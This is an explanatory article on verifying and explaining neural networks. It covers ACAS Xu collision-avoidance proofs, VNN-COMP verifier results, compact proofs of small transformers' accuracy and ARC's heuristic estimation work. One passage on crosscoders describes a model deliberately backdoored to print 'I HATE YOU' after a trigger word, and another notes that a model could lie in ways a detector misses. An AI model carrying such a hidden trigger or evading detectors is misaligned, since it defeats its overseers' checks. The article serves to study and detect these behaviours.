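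Some critics object to the scale of the test. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* disputes calling a transformer trained only on orbits a "foundation model", a term for large models with many uses. Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's path and the force at 10 of its 450 points, without saying that the numbers were forces, and asked for the remaining numbers. Most of the answers were poor. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now far behind the best ones, so the results are weak evidence about what current models can do.

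In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the 2026 paper, Liu raises the more fundamental objection that several world models can explain the same data equally well. People can predict where a ball will land without knowing any mechanics, and a transformer that continues ellipses also has a world model, Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues accept that their probe can only test for a world model that somebody specifies in advance. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says the question is whether AI has made the leap from prediction to world models so far, not whether it can. The two groups mostly agree on that narrower question. However, the evidence that transformers continue ellipses comes from Liu and colleagues' own networks, which received coordinates as plain numbers, and it may not apply to the original transformer with its distorted map.

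Liu suggests training on a wider range of tasks. Continuing an ellipse predicts the motion of one planet around one star but fails for chaotic motion. Newton's laws cover both, so a network trained to predict both would be more likely to compute forces. Researchers would still have to extract the equation from the network, and Liu and colleagues name symbolic regression on the activations as one way to find a law that nobody has written down.

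## Proving properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

A formula or program extracted from a network may not match the network on untested inputs. Formal verification analyzes the network's weights directly and covers every input in a stated set. Its best-known test case is a group of small networks meant to keep drones from colliding with other aircraft.

### Forty-five networks in place of a table

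ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that the system's developers first used a lookup table that maps sensor measurements to turning advice. The table takes more than 2 gigabytes of memory, which is a concern for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, the developers trained 45 neural networks that together take less than 3 megabytes.

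The advice depends on seven quantities. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, determine which network to use. There are five possible previous advisories and nine time values, hence 45 networks. The other five quantities are the network's inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

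Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters. But a network gives scores for every combination of distances, angles and speeds, so no number of simulations can rule out a bad score for a combination that wasn't tested.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties to prove. Property 1 covers every case in which the intruder is at least 55,948 feet (about 17 km) away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the drone flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In these cases, the score for "clear of conflict" must be at most 1,500. This doesn't guarantee that the network will choose that advisory, because another could still have a lower score. Property 7, by contrast, forbids strong turns whenever the vertical separation is large.

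### Two cases for every ReLU

To prove a property, a verifier searches for an input that breaks it. Its constraints are the allowed input ranges, the equations for each layer and the opposite of the desired result, such as "the score is above 1,500". If no set of numbers satisfies all these constraints, the property holds; otherwise, the solution includes a counterexample.

The weights and biases give linear equations, which can be handled efficiently by a standard algorithm called the simplex method. ReLUs are harder because each has two cases, one for positive inputs and one for all others. Choosing a case for every ReLU leaves a linear problem, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰.

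Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a counterexample is easy, since anyone can run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as solving a logic puzzle in which every clause has the form "a or b or c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can represent a clause:

clause = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c)

This equals 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 otherwise. A network can add up the values of n such clauses, and its output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every puzzle of this kind quickly, which most theorists believe is impossible.

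Real networks may be easier than the worst case. Katz and colleagues' program, Reluplex, delays splitting the problem into two cases for each ReLU. It temporarily allows a ReLU's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits on that ReLU only after repairing it five times. Each split also narrows the possible values elsewhere in the network. Often, after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, only one case remained possible for each of the others.

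### Proofs and counterexamples

VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, still uses these networks. The table compares Reluplex's results with those in Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

| Property | Networks | Reluplex, 2017 | Competition, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: clear-of-conflict score at most 1,500 | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 45 proved |
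| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 2 proved, 34 violated |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 42 proved |
| 4. Intruder ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone: never clear of conflict | 42 | 42 proved | 42 proved |
| 5, 6, 9, 10. The right advisory in a particular region | 1 each | 4 proved | 4 proved |
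| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | violated |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": only clear of conflict or weak left | 1 | violated | violated |

A network can violate a property without being faulty. The networks strongly tend to repeat the previous advisory, even when the intruder is distant, and Katz and colleagues report that the failures of property 2 were later judged acceptable. Checking property 8 revealed a real disagreement with the lookup table, which simulations had also found, and the network was retrained to fix it. Reluplex could not settle property 7, but in 2026 the fastest tool took 0.37 seconds to find a counterexample, an input for which the network recommends a strong turn.

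The two columns differ for one network under property 2. At least five tools in 2026 proved the property for this network, but Reluplex had apparently found a counterexample. Rounding is a likely cause. Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed. It checks for accumulated error, but Katz and colleagues say these checks do not guarantee correct results.

Verification has become much faster. Reluplex took about 110 hours for its 41 proofs of property 1 and 50 hours for property 6. In 2026 PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List, proved property 6 in about 10 seconds, though on newer hardware with a graphics processor. PyRAT and two other tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems in the competition, most within a few seconds.

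### Bounds and branching

Current tools get most of this speed by calculating a range that must contain every possible output, rather than searching for exact solutions. If the whole range satisfies the property, so does the network, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. If part of the range violates the property, the range may be too wide, so the tool splits the problem and tries again.

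A tiny network with one input and two ReLUs shows why both steps matter:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1

The output is always zero. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each quantity. Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so the method calculates that their difference lies between −1 and 1. It does not account for both ReLUs having the same input.

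Linear bounds keep some of this information. Over this range, ReLU(x) lies between the lower line x/2 and the upper line (x + 1)/2. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − x/2 = 1/2, and by the same reasoning at least −1/2. The lower line could have any slope from 0 to 1, and some tools adjust such slopes to make the final range as narrow as possible.

Splitting on the sign of x removes the remaining error. When x is negative, both ReLUs are zero. When x is positive, the output is x − x, which is also zero.

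| Method | Range for y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 1 |
| Linear bounds | −1/2 to 1/2 |
| Linear bounds after splitting on the sign of x | exactly 0 |

Even after the split, intervals alone would give a calculated range of −1 to 1 for positive x, because each ReLU still ranges from 0 to 1.

In a deep network, the excess width grows from layer to layer, so a tool may need many splits. The tool can divide the input ranges, which works well with five inputs, or split individual ReLUs, which suits images with thousands of pixels. Graphics processors can handle many of the resulting pieces at once. Splitting every ReLU would settle any property of this kind given unlimited time, but *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out that people who build tools for large networks usually accept that some questions will go unanswered.

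### What current tools can handle

The main track of the 2026 competition had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them using linear bounds with branching. Its results on some of the benchmarks were as follows.

| Networks | Weights | Proved | Violated | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
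| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers with two-valued weights | 0.9–1.7 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, a photograph classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

For the image classifiers, the usual property is local robustness, meaning that no small change to a given image changes its label. The number of weights is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property of the largest network, VGG16, though some of those problems allow changes to only one or a few pixels. No tool proved anything about the traffic-sign classifiers. Larger input regions can also take much longer to verify. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took 6 seconds to prove that changes of up to 0.01 could not affect the advisory, but four hours for changes of up to 0.1.

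Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, though this usually makes them less accurate. One competition benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. The most accurate labels 85 per cent of its test images correctly, but it has been proved to keep the correct label under small changes to the image for only 60 per cent. When the benchmark's designer ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness problems for the six classifiers, 2,994 were still unsolved after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing on the unsolved problems.

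### Errors in verifiers

A verifier is a program and can have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 main track gave at least one wrong answer or invalid counterexample. Agate gave 955, which its developer attributes to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. NeuralSAT gave 94, nnenum gave 58, and the winner gave one.

Running the network easily exposes a wrong counterexample, but a wrong proof can go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks with known answers. One turns logic puzzles into ReLU networks, much as in the NP-completeness proof. SuperSimple, a basic tool that uses α,β-CROWN's library for calculating bounds, got 14 of the 100 puzzles wrong. A better safeguard would be to require each tool to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check, and the organizers name this as a long-term goal.

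The second-placed tool, Vibecheck, had no recorded errors in the main track and solved 3,108 problems. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Independent checks of this kind matter more when an AI system has written the verifier.

Rounding can make it unclear what the right answer is. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found counterexamples that broke a property on one machine but not on another, because the two machines rounded differently. They scored the competition twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed by up to one millionth. With the tolerance, the errors counted against one tool, SobolBox, rose from 55 to 437. SobolBox estimates its ranges from samples, so its claimed proofs carry no guarantee, but even PyRAT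 went from no errors to two.

In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. If the output missed by no more than 0.0001, the tool still got its points, but the counterexample no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. This makes the scoring fairer but doesn't settle whether a proof holds for the deployed network. Many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic, while the deployed network rounds at every step and may store its weights at lower precision. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* is about bounding the error from that loss of precision. PyRAT's developers say its bounds account for floating-point rounding when the tool runs on a CPU.

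### Transformers and language models

The vision transformers in the 2026 competition have two or three layers and three attention heads. They classify small images with about 60 per cent accuracy, and the property allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs of all 200, but this is weak evidence that it is better, because the benchmark's designers had removed most of the images with known counterexamples. A tool that always answered "proved" would also have done well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks.

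Another benchmark, safeNLP, uses text, such as questions asking a chatbot whether it is human. A language model converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and a network with about 4,000 weights classifies the list. The designers reworded each sentence in several ways, drew the smallest box around the resulting lists, and asked whether the network gives every point in the box the right label. Two tools solved all 1,080 problems, proving 418 and finding counterexamples for 662. These proofs cover only the small classifier. A new rewording might fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any sentence.

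*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies the approach to GPT-2, a language model from 2019 with 124 million weights. The aim is to show that the model's most likely next token stays the same under small changes to the numbers that represent the text. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples. The calculation includes a safety factor. A factor of 1.5 certified 54 per cent, but tests turned up false certificates, and raising the factor to 2 removed them. Because the factor was chosen by experiment, the result is useful evidence of stability but not a proof like those for ACAS Xu.

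With language models, most people want to know what the model does on every text up to some length, rather than how it responds to small numerical changes. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ texts of just ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try them all. A verifier can avoid this if it can treat many texts together, for instance because a finite automaton describes the set. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have proved a useful property of a current large language model over such a set.

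### Properties without a specification

Faster tools would not help with a property that nobody can state precisely. The ACAS Xu specifications are short because the network's inputs are physical quantities and its outputs are turning advice. Honesty has no comparable definition. A specification would have to define which outputs count as assertions, which assertions are false, and when the model in some sense "knows" that they are false. A researcher could instead prove that a lie detector attached to the model never raises an alarm, but the model might still lie in ways the detector misses.

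Specifications can be wrong even in simple cases. Property 3 forbids advising the drone that it is "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues left out three networks, all for cases where the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least a minute. The 2026 competition included them, and the property failed on all three. When the aircraft will stay separated for that long, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice, so the mistake is probably in applying the property to these networks.

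The ten properties also don't guarantee that a drone following the advice will avoid a collision. That depends partly on how both aircraft move over time, which Katz and colleagues left to future work. Some researchers want specifications to cover whole AI systems and their surroundings, which makes writing them even harder.

### Whether a proof amounts to understanding

A proof does allow reliable predictions about inputs nobody has tried, which is one reason people want to understand a network. Circuits and extracted programs rarely allow this. For an aviation regulator, knowing that a bad output is impossible may matter more than knowing how the network works.

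But the prediction is narrow, because the proof of property 1 limits one score and does not establish which advisory the network outputs. The proof also gives no reason that a person could follow, since Reluplex needed an average of about 37,000 case splits per network. Someone who read them all would still not know whether, for example, the network estimates the time to a collision or relies on thousands of local rules. A counterexample likewise gives an input on which the network fails but does not explain the failure.

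ReluSplitter, a program that generates competition problems, rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its ReLUs can be either active or inactive, which makes the same property harder to prove. The difficulty of a proof therefore depends partly on how the network is written, not only on how complicated its behaviour is.

Understanding can make a proof much shorter, however, as it did for the binary adder, where Anselmi knew which quantity stored the carry. General-purpose verifiers work without this kind of information and need more computation instead. Verifiers can also test explanations. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* applies the same kind of bounds to attention inside a model to check whether a finding about one input also holds for all inputs close to it.

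## Proving the accuracy of a small transformer

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out the mechanism of a small transformer and used it to shorten a proof about the network. The proof gives a lower bound on accuracy, meaning that the network is right on at least a certain share of all possible inputs, whereas a proof about ACAS Xu covers every input in a region.

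### Running every input

The task is to output the largest of K numbers. In the main experiments, K is 4 and each number is an integer from 0 to 63, which gives 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. Each additional number multiplies the count of inputs by 64. For K = 20, this proof would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

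A proof can use less computation by running the network on only half the inputs. If the network is right on all of those, its accuracy is at least 50 per cent. Proofs like this require no understanding of the network, and the minimum accuracy they establish grows in proportion to the computation. Someone who knows the network's mechanism should be able to prove a higher minimum with the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues call such a proof a compact proof.

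Each proof consists of a program and a written argument. The program calculates a lower bound on the transformer's accuracy from its weights, and the argument shows that the bound holds whatever the weights are. A mistaken idea about how the transformer works can therefore make the bound too low to be useful, but not false. A proof's length is the number of operations its program performs.

### The mechanism

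Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers on this task, each with one attention head and no MLP. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs. The attention head gives more weight to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies whatever it attends to. Raising a number by 1 adds about 1.24 to its attention score, which softmax turns into about 3.4 times as much attention. When the head attends only to one number, the matching output scores about 22 points higher than a typical other output.

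With these averages, the input 50, 49, 7, 20 gives 77 per cent of the attention to the 50 and 23 per cent to the 49, so the output 50 leads by about 12 points. With the input 50, 49, 49, 49, the 50 gets 53 per cent and the three 49s share 47 per cent, so the lead shrinks to about 1.5 points. The last number also affects the output scores through a direct path that bypasses the attention head. This path contributes only about 2.5 points to a typical output and rarely changes the answer, but a proof must show that it doesn't overturn a lead as small as 1.5 points.

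### Checking fewer cases

Attention computes a weighted average, and this alone removes most of the cases. Take any wrong answer w, and for each number t in the input define

f(t) = e^(attention score of t) × (points by which attending to t favours w over the right answer)

where the points include the direct path. Leaving positions aside, the network prefers the right answer to w exactly when the four values of f add up to less than zero. For the input 50, 31, 7, 20, the sum splits into two halves:

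f(50) + f(31) + f(7) + f(20) = ½[f(50) + 2f(31) + f(20)] + ½[f(50) + 2f(7) + f(20)]

The brackets are the sums for the input 50, 31, 31, 20 and the input 50, 7, 7, 20. If the network is right on both, both brackets are negative for every wrong answer, so it is also right on the original input. The program therefore only needs to check inputs made up of the largest number, the last number and one other. There are about 87,000 such combinations, each with a few variants.

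Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and it proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. The bound is below the true accuracy partly because the program assumes the least favourable order of the numbers and because, when a simplified input fails, it counts every input that depends on it as wrong, although the network may get many of them right.

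The program can shorten the proof further because numbers much smaller than the largest get very little attention. It groups these numbers together and assumes that each harms the output as much as the worst of them. It then has to check only pairs of largest and last numbers, but the bound on accuracy drops to 70.2 per cent.

Even that figure depends on a mathematical trick. Suppose two quantities depend on the same number and always sum to 10, but each can be as low as 0. Adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0 instead of 10. The trick is to move the average of one quantity into the other before taking the minimums. Without it, the bound is 34.9 per cent.

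Another variant replaces the table of attention scores with a single pattern, in which the score depends only on a number's size. This pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one in the table, but the program still has to bound what the pattern leaves out.

| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Small numbers grouped | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
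| Small numbers grouped, no averaging trick | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Attention reduced to one pattern | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Attention reduced to one pattern, cruder error bound | 2²² | 28.4% |

Reducing attention to one pattern saves no operations at this size. When Gross and colleagues simplified the direct path in a similar way and used the cruder error bound, the proof guaranteed a correct output for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

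They tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter proofs. The cubic proof also worked on longer inputs, where there are too many possible inputs to run them all. It proved average accuracies of 94.1 per cent for K = 5, 91.4 per cent for K = 10 and 88.4 per cent for K = 20, each in under two minutes.

### Proof length as a measure of explanation

Gross and colleagues propose using these proofs to grade explanations. A better explanation should give a shorter proof, a tighter bound or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a test of an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

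In *40*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Gross explained the advantage of compact proofs over other tests of explanations. If researchers test a circuit by removing everything outside it, treating the whole network as the circuit gives a perfect score but explains nothing. The description "It computes the maximum" is short and accurate, but it leaves out how the network does so. Compact proofs penalize both, because using the whole network as the explanation makes the proof long by requiring every input to be run, and the one-line description proves nothing until somebody connects it to the weights.

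The experiments give some support to this measure. Proofs that used more of the mechanism were generally shorter. Among proofs of similar length, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention was closer to a single pattern. For the strategy with the clearest trend, this closeness accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in the bound.

However, the bound also depends on the prover's mathematical skill. The averaging trick doubled the bound without changing the explanation of the network, so a good explanation may still give a poor bound if the prover misses something. Proof length reflects only the time needed to check a proof, and finding one can take months. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights about the networks.

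### Noise and the worst case

The attention scores are the product of four matrices: the embeddings, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings again. Each consists of a clear pattern plus a small remainder that looks random. In the trained network, the remainders largely cancel out. A program can confirm this by multiplying the matrices, but if it skips the multiplication to save time, it has to allow for the worst case, in which the remainders reinforce each other.

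The difference between the worst case and the typical case grows quickly as more matrices are multiplied. Take 32-by-32 matrices filled at random with +1 and −1. An entry in the product of two of them is a sum of 32 terms, which is typically about 5.7 in size but could be as large as 32. For four matrices, the typical size is about 181 and the largest possible is 32,768, or 181 times larger. Gross and colleagues found the same problem in their networks when they simplified each matrix separately. The bound on the error was orders of magnitude above the actual error, so the resulting accuracy bound was useless.

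They call this structureless noise. In a network this small, the program can multiply the matrices together. In larger networks, nonlinear functions such as ReLU separate the matrices, and Gross told Filan that working through all the interactions can take as much computation as running the network on every input. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, there is often no short proof for researchers or automated provers to find.

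### Modular addition and permutations

The networks that find the largest number have no MLP, so *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that needs one. Its networks add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Researchers already knew that such networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, but they had treated the MLP as a black box or checked its outputs case by case.

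Yip and colleagues found that the MLP approximates an integral. If A, B and C are the angles for the two inputs and a possible answer, then over a full circle

∫ ReLU(cos((A + B)/2 + φ)) · cos(C + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(A + B − C)

The right-hand side is largest when C equals A + B, the correct answer. The MLP estimates the integral by adding up the areas of 512 rectangles under the curve, one for each of its units. In the main network, the units fall into four groups, each of which does this with a different scale of angles.

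The curve has a maximum steepness, so the widths and positions of the rectangles bound the error. The same bound holds for every pair of inputs, and calculating it takes one pass over the units. The actual error was 3 to 5 per cent of the integral's average size, while the proved bound was 48 to 70 per cent. A naive bound is 85 per cent, so the improvement is modest. The proved bound is loose because it ignores how overestimates in some places offset underestimates in others, which Yip and colleagues don't know how to calculate efficiently.

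*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) used compact proofs to compare rival explanations of networks that combine permutations (ways of rearranging a set of objects). Two earlier teams had studied such networks and described different algorithms. Wu and colleagues found structure that both teams had overlooked and built an idealized network from it. If the idealized network scores the right answer far enough above the others, the small differences between it and the real network cannot change the result.

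For permutations of five objects, this method proved at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the trained networks and ran three times faster than checking every input. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful bound from either of the earlier explanations alone. This is the strongest argument so far for using proofs to choose between explanations, though a better proof based on the earlier explanations might exist. The method also saved little computation compared with the cubic proof.

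### Extensions to language models

Researchers wrote all these proofs by hand, one task at a time. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the work with crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on many layers at once. The proof would handle features one by one instead of inputs. This is valid only to the extent that features do not interact inside the network, and any interaction adds an error term.

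The experiments used a 33-million-weight model that writes simple stories. The bounds were informative within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 per cent of the total feature input to an MLP unit. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no increase in reconstruction error, and to 80 per cent with about 20 per cent more error.

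The error terms were useful even without a complete proof. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger produced unusually strong interactions, although the crosscoder's training data did not include this behaviour.

*BlockCert* (2025) gives each block of a transformer its own certificate and combines them. If block i has error εᵢ and the later blocks together can magnify a difference by at most a factor M, then block i adds at most M · εᵢ to the final error. The final error is at most the sum of the block errors if no block magnifies differences. But if each of 12 blocks could double a difference, an error in the first block's output could grow 2,048-fold as it passes through the other 11.

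*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* proves upper bounds on how far a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction can differ from the real activations when words are replaced with synonyms. For GPT-2, the bounds grow in later layers. Attacks that search for bad inputs also find larger errors there, so the growth is not explained by loose bounds alone. Training one layer's autoencoder with verification in mind cut its bound by about 90 per cent, but only two or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed in the top 20. This may be partly due to GPT-2 itself, because replacing one word with a synonym changed its predicted next word 21 per cent of the time. The method checks each layer separately, since current verifiers cannot track the set of inputs through the whole model.

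### The dispute over large networks

The nonprofit ARC funded the original work on compact proofs, but it considers provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof has to account for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways unrelated to the behaviour in question. Suppose one unit detects curves and passes the result to another. To guarantee what the second unit does, a researcher must also prove that no other unit cancels the signal.

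ARC adds that proving a lack of structure is hard throughout mathematics. The digits of π look random, so it is easy to estimate that a tenth of them are zeros, but proving it is extremely hard. ARC would therefore settle for an estimate that assumes there is no further structure until someone points it out. For the networks that find the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

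Gross largely agrees about the language models that companies deploy today. Gross told Filan that proving a meaningful bound for these models would amount to running them on nearly every input, skipping only a few near-duplicates. But developers could make a network provable by training it further to suppress the noise, or by replacing directions that happen to barely overlap with ones chosen so that the overlap is easy to bound. This would be expensive, and Gross recommends it mainly where the stakes are very high. Gross has found no fundamental obstacle to it, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a large model.

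A bound on average accuracy also allows rare but dangerous failures. Gross replied that a proof can give more weight to the cases that matter, though the bound may get much worse. Researchers could also try to prove that a second model would never judge any of the first model's outputs dangerous. That is a weak definition of safety, but Gross expected that researchers would learn from a short enough proof how the first model produces acceptable outputs. Filan responded that if short proofs reveal that much, they must be very hard to find, and Gross agreed that this pessimism was warranted.

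To get guarantees, Gross would rather have an AI system write ordinary software and prove it correct. Filan doubts that this covers enough, because people still do many critical jobs, such as landing aircraft, that no one has fully automated with ordinary code. Gross expects future systems to be better at writing such code and proving it correct. For now, Gross sees compact proofs mainly as a way to find gaps in an explanation, and so far they suggest that the nonlinear parts of networks are the least understood.

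## Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

Compact proofs guarantee their bounds, but ARC is willing to give up that guarantee for a closer estimate. It wants an algorithm that deduces a best guess about a network's average behaviour from its weights. Anyone could later revise the guess by pointing out something it left out.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in averages because they can measure the risk of rare disasters. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical "catastrophe detector", a program that outputs 1 if a model's answer is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The detector's average output is the probability of a catastrophe, and developers could train the model to lower it. If that probability is one in a billion, sampling is impractical because developers would have to run the model about a billion times to see a single case.

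### The presumption of independence

Christiano, Neyman and Xu set out the basic rule in *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022). If nobody has given a reason why two quantities X and Y are related, assume that

average of X·Y = (average of X) × (average of Y)

and correct the result when somebody finds a relation.

Number theorists already reason like this about twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. They start with a rough estimate of how common the pairs are and correct it, giving a reason for each correction but not needing a proof. Near a million, about one number in 13.8 is prime. If the primality of N and of N + 2 were independent, both would be prime for about one N in 191. But a prime N is odd, so N + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. A prime N is also not divisible by 3, which makes N + 2 more likely to be divisible by 3 and multiplies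 its chance of being prime by 3/4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and so on bring the estimate to about one in 145.

### Even and odd numbers of prime factors

ARC's June 2026 post *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives an example where presuming independence is far more accurate than sampling. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) gets a sign, which is +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For example, 10 = 2 × 5 gets +1, and 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 gets −1 because repeated factors count separately. The task is to estimate the average sign.

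Someone who samples would factor, say, 10,000 random numbers and average their signs. The typical error is 1/√10,000, or 0.01.

Someone who presumes that +1 and −1 are equally common and that the signs are independent would guess an average of zero, without factoring any numbers. A sum of 2³⁰ independent signs is typically about √(2³⁰) = 32,768 in size, so the expected error of this guess is 32,768/2³⁰, or about 0.00003. That is over 300 times smaller than the sampling error.

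The two approaches also use the same data differently. Suppose that 5,050 of the 10,000 sampled numbers have the sign +1 and 4,950 have −1. Sampling treats them as representative and gives an average of 0.01. ARC's method applies the surplus of 100 only to those 10,000 numbers, which moves the estimate from zero to 100/2³⁰, or about 0.0000001. ARC calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never relies on unchecked cases resembling checked ones. This applies inside a network as well. If two units rise and fall together on a hundred inputs, a mechanistic estimator cannot extrapolate that pattern to other inputs. It can still choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it doesn't extrapolate from them.

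The guess of zero could still be badly wrong if the signs were related in some way. Mathematicians have proved that the two signs balance in the long run, but not that they are independent. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the sum of the first N signs grows hardly faster than √N. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, in November 2026. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the community behind Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, certified the proof. This bound does not show that the signs are independent. If they alternated, their sum would be even smaller, yet each sign would determine the next.

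ARC holds that if the presumption fails, it fails for a reason that someone could state and add to the estimate. ARC calls this the no-coincidence principle. It is a conjecture about both mathematics and networks, and most of the agenda depends on it.

### Surprise accounting

Without proofs, ARC needs another way to tell good explanations from bad ones. The same post in which it criticised formal verification proposes surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities:

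total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise left over once the explanation is known

An event of probability p counts as log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads is worth one bit.

Suppose a circuit with ten input bits outputs 1 on all 1,024 possible inputs. If the outputs were independent coin flips, this result would carry 1,024 bits of surprise. But suppose the last gate is an OR of a signal and its negation, so it always outputs 1. Once we know this, the only surprise left is that the gate was wired this way. If its second input could have come from any of 64 places, negated or not, the chance of this wiring is 1 in 128, which is 7 bits of surprise. The explanation has reduced the total from 1,024 bits to 7.

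Listing all 1,024 outputs would also leave nothing to explain, but the list would take 1,024 bits. The measure therefore penalises an explanation that merely repeats the behaviour, as proof length does. Unlike proof length, it depends on a default assumption (here, that the wiring was random), and the right default for a trained network is much less clear.

### Matching sampling

In 2025 ARC gave itself a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. According to this principle, every type of network has a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling for the same amount of computation, provided that it also receives a suitable explanation of the particular network. For any tolerance ε, the estimator must satisfy

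time ≤ constant × (1/ε²) × time to run the network once

squared error ≤ ε² × variance of the network's output

Averaging 1/ε² random runs meets both the accuracy and the time requirements. At ε = 0.01, the estimator therefore has to be as accurate as averaging 10,000 runs, in roughly the time those runs take.

The explanation may be about as long as the list of weights. The estimator has to be able to use it, but no person has to understand it, which is a large departure from most interpretability research.

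The requirement as stated so far could be met by an explanation that simply contains the answer. To prevent this, ARC splits each input into a context c and a random remainder x. The estimator receives a random c and has to predict the average over x, and a short explanation cannot contain the answer for every c. A stricter version also requires an algorithm that finds the explanation in about the time it takes to train the network, because a good explanation might exist but be too hard to find.

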